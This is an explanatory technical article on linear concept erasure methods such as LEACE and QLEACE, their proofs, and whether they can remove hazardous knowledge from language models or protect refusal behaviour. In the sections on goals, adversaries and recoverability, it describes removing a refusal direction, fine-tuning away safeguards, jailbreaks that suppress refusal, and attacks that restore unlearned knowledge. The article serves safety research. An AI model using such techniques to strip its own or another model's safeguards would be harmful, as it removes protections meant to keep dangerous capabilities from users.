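# Can linear concept erasure remove or protect safety-relevant features in language models?

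## Removing a feature, protecting a feature, and the adversaries involved

Linear concept erasure edits a neural network's internal representations so that no linear classifier can detect a chosen concept in them, such as the gender of the person a text describes. The method grew out of fairness research. AI safety researchers have since tried it and related methods on large language models, sometimes to remove unwanted features, such as knowledge useful for building weapons, and sometimes to learn how a hostile user might remove features that should stay, especially a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The method's usefulness depends on who the adversary is and how much access they have to the model.

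### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers before it predicts the next token. The vector for a token at a given layer is called an activation or representation. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds to this vector instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. If x is the stream as it enters a layer and f is that layer's computation, the stream leaves as x + f(x), though attention layers also use the streams of other tokens.

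Whatever one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless some layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few components do this by adding the negative of what is already there. The additive design also makes a concept harder to remove, because after an edit at one layer, later layers can compute the concept again from whatever remains.

The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A concept is a direction if one fixed vector in this space corresponds to it, so that the further an activation lies along that vector, the more strongly the concept is present. In the standard example, from word vectors, "queen" lies close to "king" plus a constant male-to-female vector. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form of the idea (networks represent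 all their features as directions) from a weak form (they represent some features that way). The strong form is false. For example, language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a spiral. The weak form has plenty of support, including for refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness in a couple of mid-sized models. But Lee and colleagues point out that finding a direction for one concept in one model does not establish one for another concept, or for the same concept in another model.

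Researchers usually find such directions with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum w · x + b from an activation x and classifies the concept as present when the result is positive. They fit the weights w and b on labelled examples, and the choice of labels can greatly affect the probe's accuracy. In an experiment that Lee and colleagues recount, probes on a network trained on records of the board game Othello distinguished black stones from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but distinguished "my stone" from "your stone" with 99%. The network had encoded the stones linearly, but by player rather than by colour.

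### From fairness to safety

Removing a direction w that a probe has found means replacing each activation x with x − (w · x)w, where w has length 1. For example, if w = (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). After the removal, the probe gives every input the same score.

Fairness researchers wanted to remove features so that decisions on hiring or loans would not depend on an applicant's race, gender or age. In an early attempt, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) used differences such as "he" minus "she" to find a gender direction in word vectors, then removed it from words that should be neutral. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that this mostly hid the bias. In response, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) proposed a repeated procedure in *Null It Out*. It trains a linear classifier, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and repeats until no linear classifier does better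 than always guessing the most common label. On word vectors with a strong gender association, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this because they had designed the method only against linear classifiers. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) replaced the repeated procedure with a single formula. Fairness research on erasure continues, and *KINDER* (2026) is among the newest methods.

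Safety researchers had two reasons to take an interest in erasure. First, they were already using probes to look for deception and hidden goals. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) cites a production defence in which Anthropic combines linear probes with separate classifiers. If a probe can find an unwanted trait, the same algebra might delete it. Second, researchers could erase a concept to test whether the model behaves differently without it.

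The word "concept" took on a broader meaning when this work moved from fairness to safety. It had referred to labels for a text, such as gender, but came to include bodies of facts, such as how to grow a pathogen. Removing information from the activations about whether a passage concerns virology is not the same as deleting the facts about virology from the model. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the earlier removal of attributes from representations from its own aim of removing conceptual knowledge from a model's parameters. Training a finished model to lose particular knowledge is called unlearning, and much of the safety evidence concerns unlearning rather than erasure in the strict sense.

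Attackers can also use this algebra. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that removing a refusal direction from chat models largely stops them from refusing.

### Two opposite goals

Removal means permanently eliminating something unwanted, such as hazardous knowledge or a bad trait like a misaligned persona. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) argues for treating this as its own objective, with hard limits on what a model can do that hold even when someone tries to elicit the behaviour.

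In the protection case, the model still has the dangerous knowledge and relies on refusal to keep it from users. The defender wants to preserve the refusal feature, and the attacker tries to erase it.

Removing a feature can damage others, because concepts share space in the residual stream. Removing dangerous biology, for example, could also damage ordinary biology. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) calculates the damage for the simple projection above. If the directions of two concepts have cosine ρ, removing one leaves the other with 1 − ρ² of its squared length. At a cosine of 0.8, the remaining concept keeps 60% of its length, and if the directions are exactly opposite, it keeps nothing.

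Using erasure to protect a feature comes close to a contradiction, because the model needs the information that would be erased. The defense would remove the linear trace of harmfulness from the activations so that an attacker finds no direction to remove. But Belrose and colleagues observe that a model can use a concept only if its outputs, and therefore its hidden states, carry information about it. A model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones must carry the difference between them somewhere. If that information were erased completely, the model's refusals would no longer depend on whether a request is harmful. So erasure could at best hide the distinction from some observers while leaving it readable by the model's own later layers.

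### Reader, editor, retrainer

The reader is an adversary who can train classifiers on the edited activations but cannot change anything. The mathematical guarantees of erasure apply to this adversary. Linear guardedness means that no linear predictor can predict the concept better than a constant guess, under any convex loss. Nonlinear guardedness extends this to all predictors, which requires the activations to be statistically independent of the concept. The model's own later layers can also be the reader, since they take the same activations as input, and they are nonlinear.

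The editor changes weights or activations directly, without training on new examples. These changes include deleting a direction, adding a vector, pruning weights and merging two models. If the defender installed the eraser as a separate step between two layers, the editor can remove that step.

The retrainer fine-tunes the model on new data. This adversary may mean no harm, because ordinary fine-tuning on benign data can also weaken safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a defence can at most make this difficult. It is unclear how difficult. They note that even an attack of thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, though obtaining suitable data might be a real obstacle.

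Which of these adversaries a model faces depends on how its developer releases it. A hosted model runs on the company's servers, and users exchange text with it. Anyone can download, run and change the parameters of an open-weight model.

| Adversary | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The company itself, and outsiders only if it hands out activations | Anyone |
| Editor | The company itself | Anyone |
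| Retrainer | The company, and customers of a fine-tuning service if it offers one | Anyone with data and computing power |

Fine-tuning services give attackers a way to tamper with hosted models. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers did this, and detecting disguised harmful training data remains an open problem. Still, the company can inspect what customers upload and close accounts. Both kinds of model also face jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, but these work through text and don't edit the weights or activations directly.

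Releasing a model's weights removes most of the developer's other defences. Users can switch off input and output filters, and nobody can recall the model. OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o when its April 2025 update proved excessively sycophantic. It has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer also can no longer see what people do with the model.

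Two things limit this risk. Serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Many users also lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But neither limits the risk much once one capable person has removed the safeguards, because others can download the altered copy.

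### Detectable, used, recoverable

A concept is detectable if some classifier can predict it from the activations better than a constant guess. The model uses the concept if changing it changes the model's behavior. The concept is recoverable if an adversary can bring it back into use after someone has removed or silenced it. People often confuse these properties. The proofs about erasure concern detectability, but removing a concept requires making it unrecoverable, and protecting one requires the model to keep using it under attack.

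A probe can detect information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. The classic demonstration is *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), which studied BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. A linear probe could tell from BERT's activations whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Erasing that information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing fine-grained parts of speech reduced it to 12.3%. Part of that drop came from the number of directions removed, 585, since removing as many random directions also reduced accuracy, to 56.5%. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) later found the 2020 erasure method too imprecise for this purpose. The phrase result still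 holds, because even an imprecise erasure that does no damage is evidence that the model wasn't relying on what was removed.

For concepts that matter to safety, too, the features that best detect a concept may not be the ones that most affect the model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B and used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network built for the purpose, to break the model's activations into thousands of separate features. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and then deleted features. Deleting features that the probe weighted heavily and to which the model's answer was also sensitive flipped 13 to 27% of answers. Deleting features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. When they ranked features on half the data and tested on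 the other half, the gap narrowed to about 12% against 8.5%, so it is real in this setting but not always wide. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Llama-3.1-8B, the method that gave the best detector of deception also did not give the best vector for producing it.

*Minionese* (2026) summarises 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some jailbreaks suppress refusal, so the model answers even though the request's harmfulness is still detectable in its activations.

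A model can also use a concept that no linear probe can detect, because later layers can pick up nonlinear traces of it. Belrose and colleagues allow the inference from "no classifier can predict the concept" to "the model cannot use it" only if the classifiers are expressive enough relative to the model.

It is hard to rule out that a removed feature can be recovered. Samanta and colleagues built a toy network that compresses sixteen features into four dimensions and reconstructs them, then trained it to stop reconstructing one feature, B. They scored it by how often an input containing B produced a higher output than one without it, where 0.5 is chance. Training lowered the score from 0.853 to 0.504, but restoring one bias term to its old value raised it to 0.820. When they let training change the internal representation too, restoring the bias term no longer worked and a linear probe on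 the hidden state fell almost to chance, but more flexible predictors still found traces of B. A large model may not behave like this toy network, but the results show that a feature can remain in a network after it disappears from the output or a linear probe fails to find it.

Work on language models supports the same conclusion. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives an information-theoretic argument that changes to a model's final decoding stage can hide knowledge from the output while the hidden states still contain it. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), an editor's attack that added a vector to the activations at each layer restored part of the supposedly unlearned knowledge without retraining.

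Retraining on the right data can teach a model things it never knew, so an adversary who retrains an unlearned model until it has the knowledge again hasn't necessarily recovered anything left in its weights. To check, the unlearned model can be compared with one that never had the knowledge. If the unlearned model reaches the same performance much faster on the same data, some of the knowledge was probably still in its weights.

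## What is proved about linear adversaries

The best-established results about concept erasure concern an adversary who can only train classifiers on the edited activations. If those classifiers must be linear, there is an exact test for when they fail to detect the concept, and a formula for the smallest edit that makes them fail.

### The definition and an easy test for it

Let X be a d-dimensional activation from a randomly chosen text, and let Z be the text's concept label, one of k classes. A linear predictor computes AX + b, which gives one score per class, and a loss function measures its error. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues consider every loss that is never negative and is convex in the prediction, meaning that the loss at the average of two predictions never exceeds the average of their losses. Squared error and cross-entropy are convex, but the plain error rate isn't. X linearly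 guards Z if, for every such loss, no other random vector would give the best linear predictor a higher expected loss.

Nobody could check that definition directly, because it compares X with every other possible random vector. But Belrose and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to each of these conditions:

- For every convex loss, the best linear predictor does no better than the best constant guess.
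- All classes have the same mean activation.
- Every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with every class label.
- Every linear predictor shows statistical parity, which here means that its average score is the same in every class.

The condition on means is the most useful in practice. A tester can find out whether a set of activations would help any linear classifier predict the class just by averaging the activations in each class and comparing the averages.

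The proof that equal class means are enough uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Because the loss is convex, a linear predictor's average loss within a class is at least the loss from giving its average prediction to every member. Because the predictor is linear, that average prediction is its prediction at the class mean. If all the class means are equal, this prediction is the same for every class, so some constant guess does at least as well as the linear predictor.

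The other direction needs only one convex loss, cross-entropy, which is also the loss that language models are trained on. Suppose the best linear predictor ignores the activation, so that A = 0. At a minimum, no small change to A or b can lower the expected loss, so the derivatives with respect to both must be zero. The derivative for b is zero only if the constant guess gives each class its true frequency p. The derivative for that class's row of A is then zero only if

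p(1 − p)(m_rest − m_class) = 0,

where m_class is the mean activation in the class and m_rest is the mean over all the other examples. Since p is neither 0 nor 1, the two means must be equal. If they differed, tilting the predictor slightly along the difference would lower the loss.

The last two conditions follow quickly. The covariance of a coordinate with a class label equals the class's frequency times the gap between the coordinate's mean in the class and its overall mean, so the covariance is zero exactly when those means are equal. The average of a linear score over a class depends only on the class mean, so classes with equal means have equal average scores. Equal average scores do not guarantee similar decisions, though, because two classes can have the same average and still fall mostly on different sides of a threshold.

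### Deriving LEACE

An affine edit replaces an activation x with Px + b, where P is a matrix and b a fixed vector. Let C be the matrix of covariances between the activation's coordinates and the labels. The edit changes these covariances to PC, so the edited activations linearly guard the concept exactly when PC = 0. With two classes, every column of C is a multiple of the difference between the class means, so sending that direction to zero is both necessary and sufficient, as the research group EleutherAI explains in a post on the method. The refusal ablation described earlier uses a related projection, which also removes a difference-in-means direction.

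Many matrices meet the condition, including the zero matrix. LEACE uses the P that changes the activations least, measured by the mean squared distance between x and its edited version. Computing this P takes three steps.

First, subtract the mean μ and whiten the data, which means multiplying by W = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. After whitening, all coordinates have variance 1 and no two are correlated. Second, rotate the axes so that the first few span the columns of WC. Only those coordinates correlate with the concept, and the projection deletes them. Third, undo the whitening. In one formula,

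r(x) = x − W⁻¹QW(x − μ),

where Q is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WC. (If some directions have no variance, a pseudoinverse takes the place of W⁻¹.)

This is the smallest possible edit because it minimizes the squared error in every original coordinate at once. Each original coordinate is a weighted sum of the whitened coordinates, and the edit has to approximate it using only those that don't correlate with the concept. Because the whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the squared error is the sum of the squared changes to the weights. The best approximation therefore sets the weights on the coordinates that correlate with the concept to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Since this holds for each original coordinate separately, the same P is best however the distance weights them.

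### A worked example

In this example, activations have two coordinates, x1 and x2, and belong to two equally common classes. After centring, the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the total covariance matrix is [[2, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]. The means differ only in x1, but x1 and x2 are correlated.

With two classes, the LEACE formula simplifies to subtracting δ times (δ · Σ⁻¹x) / (δ · Σ⁻¹δ) from a centred activation x, where δ is the difference in class means. Σ has determinant 1.75 and inverse [[1, −0.5], [−0.5, 2]] / 1.75. For δ = (2, 0), the subtracted part is (x1 − 0.5 x2, 0), so LEACE maps (x1, x2) to (0.5 x2, x2). The mean squared change is the average of (x1 − 0.5 x2)², which is 2 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75.

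The simple projection from the fairness literature deletes x1, mapping (x1, x2) to (0, x2). Its mean squared change is the variance of x1, which is 2.

Both edits work, and so does any other edit that maps (x1, x2) to (c x2, x2) for some number c, because x2 has the same mean in both classes. The mean squared change is 2 − c + c², which is smallest at c = 0.5. This is why the best projection is usually oblique, meaning that it moves points at a slant to the surface they land on, not at right angles. The guardedness condition fixes the direction that P destroys but leaves open what replaces x1. LEACE uses the best linear prediction of x1 from x2, which is safe because that prediction has the same mean in both classes.

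LEACE and the orthogonal projection hide the same information here. Each output contains only x2, so someone with either output can compute the other, and a new classifier can learn the same from both. LEACE's advantage is that its output is closer to the original activations, which the rest of the network learned to use.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) removes the same direction as LEACE but chooses c to preserve the covariance between the activations and a task label. If that covariance were (1, 1) in the example, the method would set c = 1, resulting in a mean squared change of 2. If it were (1, 0), no value of c would preserve it, because the task would depend on exactly the direction being removed.

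When the two directions nearly coincide, a linear map can still remove one and keep the other, but it must greatly stretch some vectors. Samanta and colleagues show that if the cosine between the directions is ρ, the map must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.67 at a cosine of 0.8 and about 7 at 0.99. They describe this as ordinary geometry and not a failure of LEACE, which is not guaranteed to preserve an unrelated task.

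A smaller edit is possible if the eraser knows each example's label. EleutherAI also gives a formula for this case, Oracle LEACE. When the labels are classes, it shifts all the examples in a class by the same vector, so that the class mean equals the overall mean. In the example, every point moves by exactly 1, so the mean squared change is 1 instead of 1.75. This suits experiments on labelled text, but a deployed system would need to detect the concept reliably before it could erase it.

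### Earlier linear methods

In their 2020 iterative procedure, Ravfogel and colleagues measured guardedness by classifier accuracy instead of loss. They needed many rounds because, after each removal, a new classifier could often find another direction that predicted the concept. They noted that each removal disables that round's classifier while changing the representations as little as possible. But the direction a good classifier uses is generally not the difference in means.

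In the worked example, the best least-squares classifier weights the coordinates in the ratio 1 to −0.5, because subtracting some of x2 cancels noise in x1. Projecting out (1, −0.5) leaves the class means differing by (0.4, 0.8). A second round removes that direction too, which leaves nothing of the two-dimensional data. Activations in a real model have far more dimensions, but the iterative method still removes many more than necessary. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of the iterative method removed 360, and a classifier still did better than guessing the most common category.

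Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, proved that the iterative method can remove more directions than necessary, and replaced it with a game between two players. One player chooses an orthogonal projection that removes a fixed number of directions, and the other chooses the linear predictor that best recovers the concept afterwards. They solved the game exactly for least-squares regression, showing that the projection should remove the direction of the covariance between the activations and the label, which is the x1 axis in the example. They found no closed-form solution for classification, because the set of orthogonal projections isn't convex. Their method, R-LACE, enlarges the set to make it convex and then alternates gradient steps between the players. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026)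 points out that the game and the iterative method aim at the same condition if both are evaluated with the same kind of probe and the same loss.

Two groups reached the covariance condition by other routes in 2022. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) computes the covariances between activations and labels, uses a singular value decomposition to rank directions by how strongly they vary with the concept, and projects out the strongest. On word vectors with a gender association, removing one direction didn't affect a linear classifier's accuracy, but removing two reduced it to 50.2%. One should be enough with two classes and centred data. The likely explanation is that without centring, the strongest direction mostly reflects the average word vector.

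Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, projected out the difference between the two class means. On the same kind of word vectors, one such projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 50.6%, which the iterative method needed 14 rounds to match. The single projection also did less damage, changing 8 of 120 nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words, while the iterative method changed 43.

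By the theorem on equal means, mean projection always achieves linear guardedness for a binary concept, and so does the spectral method if it removes every direction that covaries with the labels. The inventors of these methods could not prove this. With two classes, the two methods are the same projection. Fair PCA also achieves linear guardedness with suitable settings. The iterative method and R-LACE have no such guarantee for classification after a given number of steps. The theorem applies to them only if they reach a point where no linear predictor beats a constant prediction, in which case the class means must be equal. In a test on gender in BERT's activations, R-LACE came close to perfect erasure, but Belrose and colleagues found LEACE about a hundred times faster.

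### Accuracy can survive

A linear classifier can still recover a linearly guarded concept, because the guarantee covers only convex losses and error rate isn't convex. Suppose activations lie on a line. Every text without the concept sits at 0. Of every hundred texts with the concept, 99 sit at 1 and one sits at −99. Both classes have mean 0, so the activations linearly guard the concept. But a threshold at 0.5 classifies 99.5% of texts correctly if the classes are equally common. This accuracy doesn't translate into a lower convex loss, because any linear predictor that does better on the points at 1 incurs a penalty at −99 that offsets the gain.

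To address this weakness, Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed a variant of mean projection that replaces means with Tukey medians, which are centre points that outliers can't move far. They proved that the variant forces every linear classifier to make at least roughly as many errors as the size of the smaller class divided by the number of dimensions. They also proved that for some datasets no single projection can force more. With 10,000 examples in the smaller class and 4,096 dimensions, the guarantee is three errors, so a worst-case guarantee about accuracy is nearly useless in a space as large as a language model's. Their experiments suggest that the worst case is rare, since plain mean projection reduced accuracy almost to chance. Still, anyone relying on LEACE for safety should measure accuracy as well as loss.

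An earlier geometric paper, *Obstructing Classification via Projection* (2021), studied the weaker goal of stopping a linear classifier from separating two classes perfectly, which only requires forcing it to make one mistake. Even so, it found that if the data lack just one possible combination of properties, there may be no projection that makes one property inseparable while keeping the others separable.

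### Classifiers built on erased activations

A developer who erases a concept usually wants later decisions not to depend on it. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) asked whether the concept could still be recovered from the predictions of a classifier trained on the activations after erasure for another task, such as sentiment classification.

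If both the concept and the sentiment classifier's answer are binary, some linear adversaries provably can't learn the concept from that answer. The proof covers adversaries that use a linear classifier whose confidence takes only two values, one for each side of its boundary, and it assumes that such an adversary can't read the concept directly from the activations. The sentiment classifier draws one straight boundary through the activations, and the adversary relabels its two sides. The combination is itself a linear classifier with two confidence values, so if it revealed the concept, the adversary could have read the concept directly from the activations, which the assumption rules out.

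LEACE doesn't automatically satisfy that assumption. An adversary with only two confidence values incurs the same loss for a point far on the wrong side as for one just across the boundary, so the outlier at −99 no longer protects the concept. In the example on the line, a binary classifier's answer reveals the concept almost perfectly even though the means are equal. A developer who wants to use the binary theorem has to check guardedness against this kind of adversary separately. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a result about decisions that assumes a limit on accuracy. If the two concept classes are equally common and no linear classifier predicts the concept with accuracy more than ε above chance, then the probabilities of any binary linear classifier's answers differ between the classes by at most 4ε, summed over both answers.

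The protection can fail when a classifier has more than two possible outputs. In one example, four clusters of activations sit at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and only the first two have the concept. The points with the concept and the points without it both have mean (0, 0), and no straight line separates the two groups. A linear classifier with four classes can still identify every point's quadrant by computing a weighted sum for each quadrant and picking the highest. The quadrant determines the concept, so a second linear classifier given only the first one's output recovers the concept every time. The protection fails because picking the highest score is a nonlinear step. Ravfogel and colleagues prove a general version for data that straight boundaries divide into regions, each belonging to a single class.

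Ravfogel and colleagues then tested this on short biographies labelled with gender and profession, using BERT's activations after R-LACE had erased gender. A linear classifier trained to predict gender directly from these activations did at most 2% better than guessing the more common gender. Labels from ordinary binary profession classifiers revealed little about gender. But when they trained a classifier specifically to produce revealing labels, four to eight labels were enough to recover gender perfectly. Leaky classifiers therefore exist, but this experiment doesn't show that training for a normal task would produce one.

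A result from *LEACE* suggests that normal training can also bring back some bias. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from a model's activations on the same kind of biographies, then measured how much more often a classifier identified the profession correctly for one gender than for the other. Erasure reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the edited activations raised it to 0.158. The gap compares men and women within each profession, and gender can remain readable there even if it is guarded over the whole dataset.

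A language model makes this kind of many-way choice in its last step. It multiplies the final activation by a matrix to get one score per token, usually for tens of thousands of tokens, and turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose a defender erased the harmfulness of a request from the activation just before that multiplication. By statistical parity, a token that begins a refusal would then have the same average score after harmful requests as after harmless ones. But which token scores highest could still depend on harmfulness, as in the four-cluster example. Earlier work had argued that a linear output layer could not recover an erased concept. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that this argument fails because the layer chooses among many tokens.

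### Different data

The theorem applies to a single distribution of activations, whose means and covariances the developer estimates from a sample in practice. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that guardedness then holds on that sample but may not hold on data not used to fit the eraser.

Part of the error is due to chance, and more data reduces it. In the worked example, with 100 texts per class, the estimated difference in means along x2 would typically be off by about 0.14, and the true class means would still differ by roughly that much after the edit. With 10,000 texts per class, the error and the remaining difference would each be about 0.014. Ravfogel and colleagues leave precise bounds for finite samples as an open problem.

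More data from the same source doesn't help if the deployed model is used on a different kind of text. Suppose the class means differ by (2, 1) on new texts instead of (2, 0). The fitted eraser turns that difference into (0.5, 1), and a linear classifier trained on the new texts can use it. An eraser for hazardous biology fitted on English textbooks could fail this way on laboratory notes or on another language. An adversary can search for such inputs, but the proof assumes a fixed distribution of texts.

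### Erasing at every layer

The guarantee also holds only where the network is edited, since later layers can compute the concept again. In the four-cluster example, the next layer can do this with two ordinary neurons by computing |x1 + x2|, which is 2 for clusters with the concept and 0 for the others. Attention can also bring the concept in from other tokens if the developer edited only some of them.

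Belrose and colleagues respond to this with concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited model and then switching them on together may fail, because each edit changes the activations that later layers produce. They therefore fit an eraser to the activations entering the first layer, apply it, run the edited activations through that layer, fit the next eraser to the output, and continue through the last layer. The iterative method could not be used this way, because removing so many dimensions at every layer makes a model output gibberish.

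Unlike an orthogonal projection, the oblique projection can lengthen vectors, and at certain layers of some models this made the activations grow without limit until the computation failed. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending LEACE with the orthogonal projection just enough to keep the total variance from rising. The blend still guards the concept because both matrices send the columns of C to zero, so any weighted average of them does too.

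They tested scrubbing by erasing part of speech from seven language models, using about four million tokens to fit the erasers and about the same number to evaluate them. The table gives the loss for four of the models in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. One control removes as many random directions as scrubbing does, and another predicts tokens from their overall frequency alone.

| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | Spectral method | Token frequency only |
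|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Erasing random directions has little effect, so the models depend on something that the erasers remove. Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech, and that the spectral method would have overstated this reliance because it also damages other features. But the Pythia 12B result suggests that even LEACE damages more than part of speech. The scrubbed model predicts text worse than a table of token frequencies, although a model that had lost only its grammatical categories should still be able to use word frequency. Some of the damage probably comes from giving layers inputs unlike any in their training.

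Part of speech is also unrepresentative of safety-relevant concepts, since almost every prediction depends on it. Scrubbing a narrow concept might harm the model's performance far less, and Belrose and colleagues call for experiments on narrower concepts that measure behaviour as well as loss. They also leave open whether a model trained with scrubbing would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

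Scrubbing gives the linear guarantee at every point where it applies an eraser, but not between those points. A layer can compute the concept from nonlinear traces in its input and use the result before the next eraser is applied. Quadratic erasure, which also equalises the covariances of the classes, removes some of those traces.

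## What is proved about nonlinear adversaries, and what no proof covers

Suppose an activation is a single number x, which has mean 0 in each of two equally common classes of text. Its standard deviation is 1 in the narrow class and 3 in the wide class. Because the means are equal, x linearly guards the concept. But a value far from 0, in either direction, very probably comes from the wide class. If both classes are normally distributed, the rule "wide if |x| is above 1.57" classifies about 74% of texts correctly, including 88% of the narrow class and 60% of the wide one.

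No linear predictor can use this difference to lower a convex loss, but a linear rule can still use it to improve accuracy, as in the outlier example earlier. A one-sided cut at 1.57 gets 62% right because it catches the wide class's upper tail. A quadratic predictor does as well as any predictor can, because the log-odds of the wide class are about 0.44x² − 1.10, which crosses zero at |x| = 1.57.

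### Why protection against every predictor requires independence

If the activations are distributed differently in two classes, some set of activations is more probable in one class than in the other. A predictor can beat the constant guess by slightly raising the probability of that class inside the set and slightly lowering it outside. So nonlinear guardedness requires the activations to have the same distribution in every class, meaning that they are statistically independent of the concept. Independence is also sufficient, because then observing an activation doesn't change the probability of any class.

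For cross-entropy there is an exact formula, which Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, use to define complete removal:

lowest loss of any predictor = H(Z) − I(X; Z).

H(Z) is the entropy of the labels, which is also the loss of the best constant guess. I(X; Z) is the mutual information between activation and label, which measures their dependence and is zero only when they are independent. In the example, H(Z) is 1 bit and the mutual information is about 0.27 bits, so the best predictor reaches a loss of about 0.73 bits.

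Independence is much harder to check than equal class means, because comparing whole distributions in thousands of dimensions would take more data than anyone could collect. Researchers train nonlinear probes instead, but a probe's failure rules out only predictors of the same kind.

### Matching more than the means

Partial guarantees exist between the two extremes. A moment of order n is the average of a product of n coordinates, so the first-order moments are the means, and the first- and second-order moments together give the covariances. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) prove that if all classes have the same moments up to order N, no polynomial predictor of degree N beats a constant guess under any convex loss. Their proof follows the linear one but uses moments instead of means, because a polynomial's average over a class depends only on that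 class's moments. They also prove the converse for cross-entropy.

In the opening example, the classes have the same first moment but different second moments, 1 and 9. Matching the second moments too would defeat quadratic predictors but not necessarily others. For instance, suppose x is 1 or −1 with equal probability in one class and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the other. The first three moments match, yet checking whether x is exactly 1 or −1 identifies the class every time.

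Each further order also requires far more computation. Activations with 4,096 dimensions have about 8.4 million distinct second-order moments and 11.5 billion third-order ones. Quirke and Belrose stop at the second order.

Their method, QLEACE, gives every class the same mean and covariance while changing the data as little as possible. It applies a different affine map to each class. The formulas for the maps and the common covariance come from optimal transport, the theory of turning one distribution into another while moving points as little as possible. In one dimension, the common standard deviation is the average of the classes' standard deviations, weighted by class frequency. In the opening example that is 2, so QLEACE doubles every value in the narrow class and multiplies every value in the wide class by 2/3. The mean squared change is 1. Since both classes were normal, they now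 have identical distributions, and erasure is complete. For other distributions, only the means and covariances are guaranteed to match.

QLEACE uses each example's label to choose how to edit it, so the edit itself can reveal the label. Suppose all the original values were whole numbers. After the edit, the narrow class contains only even numbers, while the wide class contains multiples of 2/3. A value of 2/3 now identifies the wide class, although the spacing of the values didn't distinguish the classes before the edit. The same happens with images, whose pixel values fill a box. Each class's map stretches and tilts the box differently, and a flexible enough network can learn to tell the classes apart by their shapes.

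Quirke and Belrose tested whether networks do this. They erased class information from the images in three standard datasets and trained several kinds of image classifier from scratch on the edited images. They measured difficulty by the area under the learning curve, which is larger when a network needs more examples to reach a low loss. The table shows this area for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with normalised pixels.

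| Network | No erasure | LEACE | Label-free quadratic | Gradient-based quadratic | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

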